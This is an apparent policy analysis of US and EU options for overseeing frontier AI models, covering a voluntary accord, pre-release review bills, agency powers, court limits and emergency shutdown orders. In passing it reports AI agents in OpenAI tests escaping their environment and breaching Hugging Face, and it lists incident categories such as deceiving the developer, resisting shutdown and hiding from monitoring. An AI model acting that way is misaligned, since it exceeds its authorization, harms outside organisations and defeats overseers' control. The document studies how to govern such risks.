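| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | January 31, 2027 | Committed |
| Internal team | Form a team to check that the controls work | December 31, 2026 | Agreed |
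| Outside auditor | Hire an independent auditor or evaluator | December 31, 2026 | Agreed |
| Board committee | Have independent directors meet to review compliance | January 31, 2027 | "Will aim to" |

The dates make the accord easier to check, since by January anyone can ask a company who its auditor is. But meeting them is little evidence of quality, because each company apparently sets its own minimum standards and could meet the deadline with weak ones. The accord has no penalty for missing a date, though it says that writing the steps into law may make sense "over time."

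The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on safety standards. Private plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development, and such meetings could raise further antitrust concerns, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A statutory standard would reduce those concerns because companies would not have to agree among themselves on how careful to be.

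### Did companies keep their 2023 promises?

The commitments that President Biden obtained in 2023 are the nearest precedent, and 16 companies eventually signed them. The companies promised internal and external security testing, work on sharing information, and technology to detect AI-generated content. The 2026 accord leaves out AI-generated content and adds the board committee and a check on whether a company's controls work. None of the accord's four layers includes a promise to publish results.

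Companies have a mixed record of keeping their earlier promises. In the study by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, OpenAI earned 83% of the available points, while the average company earned little more than half. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* (2024) reports that MIT Technology Review found progress in 2024 on testing, cybersecurity and watermarks for AI-generated content, but less on public reporting of what models can do and on channels for outsiders to report problems. After the 2024 election, FedScoop asked the 16 signatories whether they would stick to the commitments, and only some said they would.

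It is also unclear how much the companies did because of the pledge. A developer that already planned to test its models for hacking ability could sign and carry on as before. The same is true of the 2026 accord, which includes some steps the companies already take or had already promised, according to WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, an Associated Press report. Voluntary promises seem to work best where companies already want to act, and a mandatory review would matter most for steps they do not want to take.

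### Mandatory proposals, from mild to strict

Under the mildest form of mandatory review, a developer must submit its model but can ignore the result. Under OpenAI's proposed federal framework, for example, CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that such a requirement is effective only if the agency has enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

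The American AI Security Act would give the reviewer's findings more weight. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on November 10, 2026. As MeriTalk describes the bill, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model and information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would have 30 days, which it could extend by another 30, to evaluate whether the model poses serious cyber threats or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The company would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but it could deploy anyway if the government didn't finish in time. A substantial modification would require a new review.

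Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. This is a good reason to involve the NSA in tests for hacking, but a weaker reason to give it the whole review, since other agencies know more about biology. The listed dangers also leave out a model escaping its developer's control, the problem the 2026 breaches made most visible.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, included loss of control in the framework she published on October 7. NIST would set standards for frontier models, including open-source ones. The government and outside groups would test models continuously, independent auditors would check compliance, and the most dangerous systems would get extra review. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the framework has no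 legislative text and that enforcement is undecided, though a committee aide mentioned civil or criminal penalties. Cantwell may well chair the committee from January, which could give her outline more influence than many finished bills.

Under full licensing, a developer can't release a model until it has convinced an agency that the model is safe enough, so a late decision delays the release. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal comes close to this by requiring testing before sale. Altman told senators in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. Licensing is difficult in practice because it requires a standard for passing, and the available tests are much better at revealing a danger than at ruling one out.

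The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar, goes furthest. It would prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and pause advanced AI development until a new agency exists. A ban avoids the problem that a review before release comes too late for a model that could do serious harm during training. But officials cannot test a model that nobody has built, so they would have to enforce the ban through something they can observe in advance, such as training compute, and that could stop many harmless models. The bill would also need to define superintelligence carefully, because the executive branch has been under orders since September 29 to call AI "super intelligence".

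| Measure | Status, early December 2026 | If the reviewer objects | If the reviewer is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | In force, voluntary | Release allowed | Release allowed |
| OpenAI's framework | Company proposal | Release allowed | Release allowed |
| American AI Security Act | In House committees | Developer must generally follow NSA recommendations | Release allowed |
| Cantwell's framework | Outline without legislative text | Undecided | Undecided |
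| Full licensing | General model for legislation | No release | No release |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposed in September | Development prohibited | Development prohibited |

### When is a review worth the delay?

A review costs society the benefits of the model while people wait for it, and it saves the damage from any failure that it catches and the developer would have missed. If C is the cost of delay, q the share of those failures that the review catches, and H the damage from one failure, the review pays for itself when the chance of a failure per release, p, satisfies

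p > C / (q × H)

Suppose, for illustration, that a review costs $50 million in delay and catches half of the failures that would each do $1 billion of damage. It would then save an average of $500 million for each release that would otherwise cause such a failure. Dividing $50 million by $500 million shows that the review pays for itself only if more than one release in ten would cause one. A review of every frontier model would probably not meet that very high threshold.

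Whether the review is worth its cost depends heavily on how much damage a failure would do. For failures that do $10 billion of damage, the review is worth its cost if they would occur in more than one release in 100. For failures that do $100 billion, the threshold drops to one release in 1,000.

| Damage from one failure | Delay costs $50 million, review catches half | Delay costs $50 million, review catches a tenth | Delay costs $500 million, review catches half |
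|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| $10 billion | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| $100 billion | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |

Nobody knows how much a delay would really cost. If a new model brought society $600 million in extra benefits a year, a 30-day delay would cost about $50 million, but a flagship model might bring ten times that benefit. Some of the benefit is better security. Google says early testers used Argon to find a flaw that exposed personal data in software used by hospitals around the world, and a longer wait would leave such flaws open. Giving trusted partners early access reduces the harm from delay, which is a good reason to keep that part of the executive order in any mandatory system.

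The share of failures that a review would catch is also uncertain. Finding a danger prevents harm only if the developer can fix it or officials can stop the release. A short review that mostly repeats the developer's own tests might catch almost nothing new. The calculation therefore favors reviewing only the few models that could do enormous damage, using testers who know something the developer does not, such as classified information about weapons.

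### Can an agency keep up?

Anthropic released new models on September 1, on September 22, and in November. If five companies each released one covered model a month and every review took 30 days, the government would always have five reviews under way and would complete 60 a year. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments in total by May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. A mandatory program on this scale would need to work at least twice as fast as CAISI has, and it would have to examine models more deeply if its recommendations were binding.

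What happens when time runs out therefore matters a great deal. De Mooy wants a maximum review period, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. That protects developers from an official who never answers. But it also means Congress could defeat the review by underfunding it, or a president could let a favored company through by telling reviewers to work slowly.

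Drug regulation works the opposite way, since a company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, even if the agency is late. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that fund reviewers, and in return the FDA aims to finish reviews by target dates. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter et al., 2008) reported that drugs approved just before those dates were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the finding using the agency's own data. If the effect is real, a 30-day deadline for reviewing a model that testers barely know could cause similar mistakes. Fees from developers could pay for more staff, and a single extension, as in Gottheimer's bill, gives reviewers an alternative to rushed approval.

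Legal authority doesn't guarantee an independent judgment either. The Federal Aviation Administration had to certify the Boeing 737 MAX, but it delegated much of the safety work to Boeing employees. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI reviewer with a small staff and a month to assess a model would be under even more pressure to accept the developer's analysis.

The comparison with drug approval also fails because a drug stays the same molecule after approval, while a model gets new tools and works with other models. De Mooy notes that existing policies set requirements for individual models, although some dangers arise when several agents share data and permissions. A review before release can cover only the setups that testers think to try, so it cannot replace monitoring afterwards.

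### Would foreign rivals catch up?

Trump's worry about a "blocker" is reasonable but easy to overstate. The best open-weight models were an estimated three months or so behind the closed ones in late 2025, so a 30-day review would take up about a third of that lead if all work stopped. But a developer can continue research and use the model internally while it waits, so it would mainly lose sales and customer feedback.

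A delay also stops foreign rivals and attackers from using the model or training on its answers in the meantime. If defenders use the extra month to repair their systems, the country may be safer when the model comes out. The competition argument is stronger against open-ended licensing or a pause, which could delay models for longer than the US lead.

Foreign developers are harder to include. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), they may refuse to submit a model to a US intelligence agency, and their own governments may object. Other governments could also copy the rule and demand that US companies give unreleased models to their intelligence services. That would be a little less likely if a civilian agency were the formal reviewer and the NSA helped with classified questions.

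### Who benefits from secret rules?

In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) argues that the large companies have read the federal framework, while open-source developers were largely left out. A coalition of groups from the left and right wants the White House to publish it. According to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, only the technology companies taking part in the reviews may see it for now, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia. A smaller company that builds a model with strong hacking abilities would have to guess what officials expect.

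The choice of trusted partners can also favor some companies. A bank that receives a model a month early can use it to find and fix weaknesses in its own systems before attackers have the same tool, while a competitor without early access cannot. De Mooy wrote in August that roughly 100 organizations had access under unpublished criteria.

Opponents of regulation argue that mandatory review would further favor large firms, which can absorb a delay that might ruin a startup. That is a real danger if the law covers small developers, but a public threshold can exempt most of them, and a published rule at least gives the rest the same information that OpenAI has. The present arrangement already has some of the drawbacks of licensing without the legal limits. Lennett reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favors light regulation, complained in June of a "continuing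 fiction of 'voluntarism'". Thierer fears that officials will use such open-ended orders to control other aspects of AI, including content.

Congress could limit the government's review power by listing the dangers it may consider. The government could keep its test questions classified and still publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review. De Mooy points to export controls on encryption, which for decades used public thresholds, such as key length, while the government's assessment methods stayed secret. She also proposes written reasons, a right of appeal and yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided. A published trigger might help a developer train a model to score just below it, but yearly figures would reveal very little.

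A statute could also specify what protection a completed review gives the developer. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had worked with the government to find security flaws in Fable 5, and officials did not object when the company announced its release plans. The government forced the model offline anyway. Congress could require new evidence before officials reverse a favorable review. This would give companies a reason to accept mandatory review and still let the government act on a danger that testers had missed.

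## Which agencies have power over frontier models?

Several federal agencies already have some power over frontier developers, under laws that Congress wrote to stop false advertising, supply the military, control exports and punish hackers. None of these laws mentions frontier models, so an agency may have to convince a court that the law it relies on covers the problem it wants to address.

### Consumer protection

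The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue a company for unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

The FTC can more easily charge a frontier developer with deception than with unfairness. If a company publishes a frontier AI framework and then ignores it, the FTC can argue that the company misled its customers. To prove unfairness in an incident like the Hugging Face breach, which did not affect OpenAI's customers, the FTC would have to show that harm to outside organizations counts as an injury to consumers.

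The FTC, unlike CAISI, can also compel documents and testimony before it accuses anyone. Its investigation of AI developers became public on September 30, 2026, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026). Two weeks later the agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and that the FTC also intends to question senior executives under oath.

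Such investigations are slow. The FTC sent OpenAI a 20-page demand in July 2023 and brought no case in the next two years. The agency generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. It usually negotiates a settlement order, often lasting 20 years, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of the order. In data-security cases, these orders often require an outside assessment every two years. Assessments under a similar order against OpenAI would resemble the audits in the FRONTIER Act, but the order would bind only OpenAI.

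### Computer-crime law

In September, Trump wrote that the government could look for bad conduct in AI with "our already existing Criminal and Civil Justice System", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. The closest federal criminal law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which bans intentionally accessing a computer without authorization. Someone who tells an AI agent to break into a bank's computers can go to prison under that law.

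The law is poorly suited to accidents because a prosecutor would have to prove intent, and carelessness is not enough. OpenAI prompted its agents to attack test systems, but no evidence has emerged that it wanted them to attack Hugging Face. The case would be stronger against a developer that kept running the same tests after several escapes, although being reckless about where an agent might go is still different from intending it to go there.

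FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable for the harm when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone, The News International reports. Victims might already be able to sue under state law for negligence, which does not require intent. Congress would probably have to pass a new law to make careless testing a federal crime.

### The reporting rule under Executive Order 14110

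Prosecutors and the FTC usually act after something has gone wrong. President Biden's order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), was an attempt to get information earlier. It told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company that was developing a potentially dangerous frontier model or showed an intent to develop one. Companies had to report:

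- their current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated threats
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company secured them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response.

Owners of large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster running at 40% of that speed would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. Officials would therefore have known of nearly every US site that could train a frontier model in a month, and could have compared those sites with the training runs that companies reported.

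The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that helps the president secure supplies for national defense. The act lets the president demand information needed to administer it, and Commerce had long used it to survey defense suppliers. The Biden administration reasoned that the government had to verify that safe and reliable AI would be available for defense. Critics replied that a survey of suppliers is very different from permanent safety reporting by companies that sell mostly to civilians. The administration's argument is more convincing for reports on the security of model weights that the military may depend on than for reports on tests of a consumer chatbot.

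The Commerce Department began demanding reports in early 2024. That September, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent regulation. It would have required quarterly reports from any company planning, within the next six months, a training run above 10²⁶ operations or a computing cluster above a slightly revised threshold. The bureau expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies. It never issued a final version, and Trump revoked the underlying executive order on January 20, 2025.

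Another president could try the same theory, as long as Congress keeps renewing the act. The power would still be limited, because it lets the government collect information but not order a developer to fix anything. The maximum fine for willfully refusing to report is $10,000, although the act also allows up to a year in prison.

### Export controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs export controls on civilian technology with military uses. Since October 2022, it has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. These controls affect who can train a frontier model abroad, but they don't restrict training in the United States.

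The strictness of the chip controls depends on the administration. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. According to Lau and colleagues, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped. Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips through data centers in other countries. Commerce did not address this loophole until November 16, 2026, when it issued an interim rule.

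The Biden administration extended export controls to model weights in January 2025 through its AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, before companies had to comply, leaving weights off the control list. In June 2026, the Commerce Department tried a broader control, on access to a running model.

On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for a particular kind of transaction, effective immediately. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip exports to China, according to Just Security. This one required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, even inside the United States. Commerce threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic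 warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes the letter as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

The central legal question is whether letting someone use a model counts as an export. Under export regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States is treated as an export to that person's home country. Giving an engineer a model's weights is probably a release, but an ordinary user receives only answers to prompts.

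Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Commerce's rules weigh against its position. In 2016 the bureau explained that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the controls. Commerce could reply that users might copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. But the rules also exempt compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, yet the letter applied to foreigners from every country.

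Rozenshtein considers a narrower theory, under which a single answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a cyber weapon. That theory might justify blocking such answers, but it would hardly justify blocking a French student who wants help with an essay, unless Anthropic's filters were too weak to tell the two kinds of request apart. The company and the government disagreed about whether they were. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. This suggests that many members doubted existing law covered remote use, though Congress sometimes passes laws only to clarify existing law.

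No court decided the question. DW reports that Commerce lifted the controls on June 30 after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks and cooperate with the government. A legal technology company that had sued over the order then dropped its case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

Commerce could therefore use the same theory again. Congress exempted export controls from the usual requirements for public comment and from most ordinary court review, so this is the fastest existing power and the one with the fewest checks. But it depends on a foreign connection, so export law would not apply to a model used only by US citizens inside a US company, however dangerous the model was.

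### What limits do courts set?

Until 2024, courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. A judge would consider Commerce's argument that access to a model is an export but would not have to defer to it. Agencies still have discretion where Congress clearly gives it to them. The FRONTIER Act would give the new Under Secretary discretion to set minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks.

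Courts are even more skeptical when an agency claims the power to decide a question of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency needed clear authority from Congress to push the electricity industry away from coal. A licensing system for all frontier models that rested on export law or the Defense Production Act would face the same objection.

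In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not let the president impose tariffs. Biden's order relied on the same law for its plan to make cloud companies report large training runs by foreign customers. Such reports are closer to the law's usual purpose than tariffs are, but the decision will make ambitious new uses of the law riskier.

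The Court has also limited agencies' power to decide complaints before in-house judges, as Accounting Today notes. An agency that wants to fine a developer for deceiving the public may therefore have to prove its case to a jury. A jury trial takes longer but protects the company from a regulator that acts as both accuser and judge.

The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, also limits what agencies can do. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that it protects computer source code, because programmers use code to communicate ideas. The argument is weaker for model weights, because people don't read them to learn someone's ideas. Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects a model's answers. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

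A ban on publishing model weights or on a model giving certain answers would carry more constitutional risk than a requirement to secure a data center. Disclosure duties fall between the two. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech. Congress could more easily defend a duty to report test results and incidents than a duty to publish opinions on disputed risks.

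### Can an agency be independent of the president?

Reformers often propose that an independent commission regulate AI, so that no president can order it to favor one company or punish another. The Supreme Court made that independence much harder to protect on June 29, 2026. It ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress cannot stop a president from dismissing FTC commissioners at will, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners* (2026).

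The law had allowed the president to dismiss FTC commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct in office. Trump removed commissioner Rebecca Slaughter because her service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities (DLA Piper, 2026). The Supreme Court's decision in her case overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected independent commissions. According to Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* (2026), the ruling covers the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. The National Constitution Center reports that the Court treated the Federal Reserve differently. But an AI regulator would resemble the FTC much more than a central bank.

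Congress could still give commissioners fixed terms, but a president could dismiss them early. CAISI's director might be easier to protect from dismissal, since a center that only tests and advises has less executive power. Congress could also require Senate confirmation, technical qualifications and published reasons for decisions, and let companies challenge those decisions in court. These measures would make interference more visible but not prevent it. The ruling also strengthens the case for testers outside the government, such as METR, because a president cannot fire their staff.

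### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026 to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Ferguson of the FTC, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and federal personnel director Scott Kupor. They have 120 days, until about February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. According to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026), the group will also review how companies report breaches and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities".

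Clayton has called the government "the cop on the beat" and said the group is considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He gave the example of Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests. By mid-October the group had told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

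No statute gives the group powers, so this instruction is a request unless a member agency enforces it. The FTC can subpoena records of an incident, for example, but a permanent reporting duty would raise the same legal doubts as Biden's rule. Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained that nobody knew whether the role would include setting safety standards or reviewing models.

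Ferguson's position shows the drawback of combining these powers. He leads an investigation of AI companies while helping to write the policy of a president who has promised not to "hinder or stifle" their industry and can now dismiss him at will. The subpoenas came after he joined the group, so there is no sign that he has been lenient with the companies. But if the FTC closes the case quietly, outsiders will have trouble telling whether the evidence was weak or the White House intervened.

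### An Under Secretary without a budget

The FRONTIER Act would avoid most of the doubts about old statutes by explicitly creating new powers, nearly all of them for the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The House text creates this office in a single line of its definitions and leaves the appointment to the Secretary of Commerce. It authorizes no money for the office and gives it no special hiring authority. The June draft had given similar duties to CAISI, along with $100 million a year for three years and permission to pay technical experts above the normal government scale.

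The Under Secretary's main rules, including those on frontier AI frameworks and licensing IVOs, would be due 180 days after enactment. Each rule would need a public comment period. If that took 60 days, only 120 days would remain to find an Under Secretary, hire staff, draft the rules and answer the comments. The office would almost certainly miss the deadline, and IVO licensing could not start until the rules existed.

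The Senate confirms the other under secretaries of commerce, but it would have no vote on this one. Skipping confirmation would save months, but it would also remove the public hearing where senators could ask about a nominee's ties to AI companies. Under the Constitution, Congress can let a department head appoint only "inferior" officers, who work under a superior's supervision. The Under Secretary would therefore have to answer to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department also promotes US industry.

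### Where should the new powers go?

Congress could instead give the powers to Homeland Security, the NSA or a new agency. The AI Kill Switch Act gives Homeland Security the power over shutdowns, and the American AI Security Act gives the NSA the power over reviews before release.

| Home | Expertise | Speed | Independence | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | CAISI's testers and export-control staff | Fairly fast, if Congress funds the office | Under Secretary answers to the Secretary | Department also promotes the industry |
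| Homeland Security | Cyber incidents and infrastructure, less on how models work | Can already receive incident reports at any hour | Secretary serves at the president's pleasure | Lower, because AI is a small part of its work |
| NSA | Best on hacking, weaker on biology and loss of control | Already reviews models | Part of the Defense Department | May want a model's abilities for its own use |
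| New agency | Has to recruit, mostly from AI companies | Probably a year or more to open | President could dismiss its heads | High, because it would regulate a few large firms |

The Atomic Energy Commission is a warning against putting a regulator in a department that promotes the industry. From the 1950s, the commission encouraged nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics thought the promotion was weakening the regulation, and in 1974 Congress moved safety regulation to a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

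A new AI agency would avoid that conflict, but the companies it regulates could still capture it in other ways. Its staff would deal with the same handful of companies every week, and many would hope to work for them later at several times their government salary. The agency would also take time to build. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened in July 2011, a year after Congress created it, even though it took over existing rules and staff from other agencies. An AI agency would inherit far fewer rules and staff.

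Homeland Security is the natural place to send urgent incident reports, because its cybersecurity agency already helps companies respond to attacks. But that agency lost about a third of its staff in 2025, and little of its work involves judging whether a model is safe. Dividing the work among agencies would use each one's skills, but a warning could reach one office and never get to the next, as happened inside OpenAI.

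Commerce is probably the best choice for the next few years, because the government's civilian testers already work there and the FRONTIER Act's rules are mostly about information. The office would need its own budget, a Senate-confirmed head and a formal link to CAISI, which the July text does not mention. The case for a separate agency becomes much stronger if Congress adopts licensing, because Commerce, which wants US companies to sell more AI, would then decide which models they could sell.

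### The European Commission's powers

The European Union has given one body most of the powers that US agencies would have to draw from several laws. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market.

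The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that is $1.5 billion. At the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day, a single continuing violation would have to last more than four years to reach that amount.

European officials also have a firmer legal basis than Commerce had in June. The AI Act specifies which models it covers, what duties apply and what the penalties are, so the Commission does not have to argue that a prompt is an export. A company can challenge a decision before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel or reduce a fine.

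The Commission is less of a model for independence. The AI Office is one of its departments, not a separate regulator, and the Commission also promotes European AI and negotiates trade with the United States. A decision against a large US developer could easily become part of a trade dispute. The office is also small, with well over 100 staff in 2025 who divide their time among research, industrial policy and enforcement. It has had its new powers for only a few months, which is too short to show how well it will use them. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

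The European rules apply mainly to models that a company places on the European market, so they might not cover a research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face breach. A US agency with authority over internal use could regulate such a model directly, and most of the leading developers are in the United States.

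## What can the government order when a model proves dangerous?

The federal government has forced frontier models offline once, in June 2026, through a disputed use of export controls. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, both in House committees in early December 2026, would create powers specifically for this purpose. Either power would be of little use unless officials learned of a danger in time.

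### How would officials find out?

Under the FRONTIER Act, every frontier developer, even one too small to need audits, would have to report a "critical safety incident" to the new Under Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The 72 hours would start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened, so the developer could not wait to finish its own investigation. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

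California's SB 53 already requires incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require them within 72 hours. Crowell & Moring lists the incidents that Senator Cantwell's framework would cover.

| Rule | Incidents that count | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Unauthorized access to weights; catastrophic harm; loss of control; deception of the developer that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
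| California SB 53 | The same list, but access to weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Resisting a shutdown; hiding from monitoring; pursuing an unintended goal; unintended conduct that kills 10 people or does $100 million in damage | 15 days |
| Cantwell's framework | Loss of control over agents; dangerous cyber capabilities; failed safeguards; unsafe recursive self-improvement | "Promptly" |

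The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so it would not count as a loss of control under California law. OpenAI would have had to report it there only if the agents' behavior met the law's test for deception. The FRONTIER Act has no injury requirement, so the breach would probably count, although the bill does not define loss of control.

An earlier report would have been more useful. One OpenAI team had noticed unauthorized activity by agents in late May. If that was a loss of control, Commerce should have heard about it more than a month before the breach. But the team might have seen it as an ordinary software fault. Congress could remove the ambiguity by defining loss of control to include any unauthorized access by a model to a system outside its test environment. This would produce more false alarms, but an office that receives too many reports can raise the reporting threshold later.

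The FRONTIER Act would also keep the reports secret from other developers. Only officials who need the information and state attorneys general who ask for the reports could read them. Congress would get an anonymized yearly summary, starting by January 1, 2028. Anthropic found its own three incidents only after OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and a confidential report from OpenAI would have given Anthropic no reason to look. The Under Secretary should therefore be able to warn other developers about a fault without naming the company that reported it.

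### How would an emergency order work?

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could apply to the whole model or only to certain users, uses or ways of accessing it. It could also allow work to continue under specified safeguards.

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination of the risk. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. If the danger is too urgent for that, the Secretary could skip the notice but would have to explain why in writing. The order would have to name the developer and the model, describe the danger, and state what would end the restrictions.

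Suppose Commerce serves a provisional order on June 1. It takes effect at once, and the developer has until June 11 to ask for a hearing. If the developer asks on the last day, the Secretary has until July 11 to hold the hearing and decide. The Secretary must share the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. However, the Secretary both brings the case and makes the final decision, and can also choose the hearing officer.

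The provisional order lapses after 45 days, on July 16, or earlier if the Secretary decides the hearing quickly and issues no final order within a week. A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, so one issued on July 16 would run until October 14. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal would require a new finding.

The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which would have to set a schedule within 10 days. The order would stay in force unless the court suspended it. Before a final order, courts could hear only constitutional claims. A company could therefore lose its main product for 45 days before any judge considered whether the evidence justified the loss.

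Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days, and a report on the use of the power at least twice a year. The Secretary would publish final orders, with redactions, but would not have to publish provisional ones.

The bill defines the trigger loosely. An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of great harm. Read literally, the definition covers a present risk of harm that could be years away. A court might reject that reading because it would give the word "imminent" almost no effect. Congress should specify how soon the harm must be likely to occur.

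### A different department, or a judge

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off users and shut the system down. The FRONTIER Act has no such standing requirement, so an order under it could go to a company that had never practiced a shutdown. Under the House text, Homeland Security would also consider rules for milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. These steps matter if a hospital or power company depends on the model.

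Homeland Security could issue an order once it determined that a covered incident "has occurred", after consulting the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours. If Homeland Security did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiry date for orders.

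Anthropic's draft bill would let a court decide whether to halt a dangerous model. CNA reports, citing Politico, that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt it, and no other agency could suspend a model. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Anthropic's June framework had also listed the use of AI to speed up AI development as a catastrophic risk, according to Quartz (2026).

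| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | Federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident that has already occurred | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a listed cause |
| Duration | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | No limit | Draft not public |
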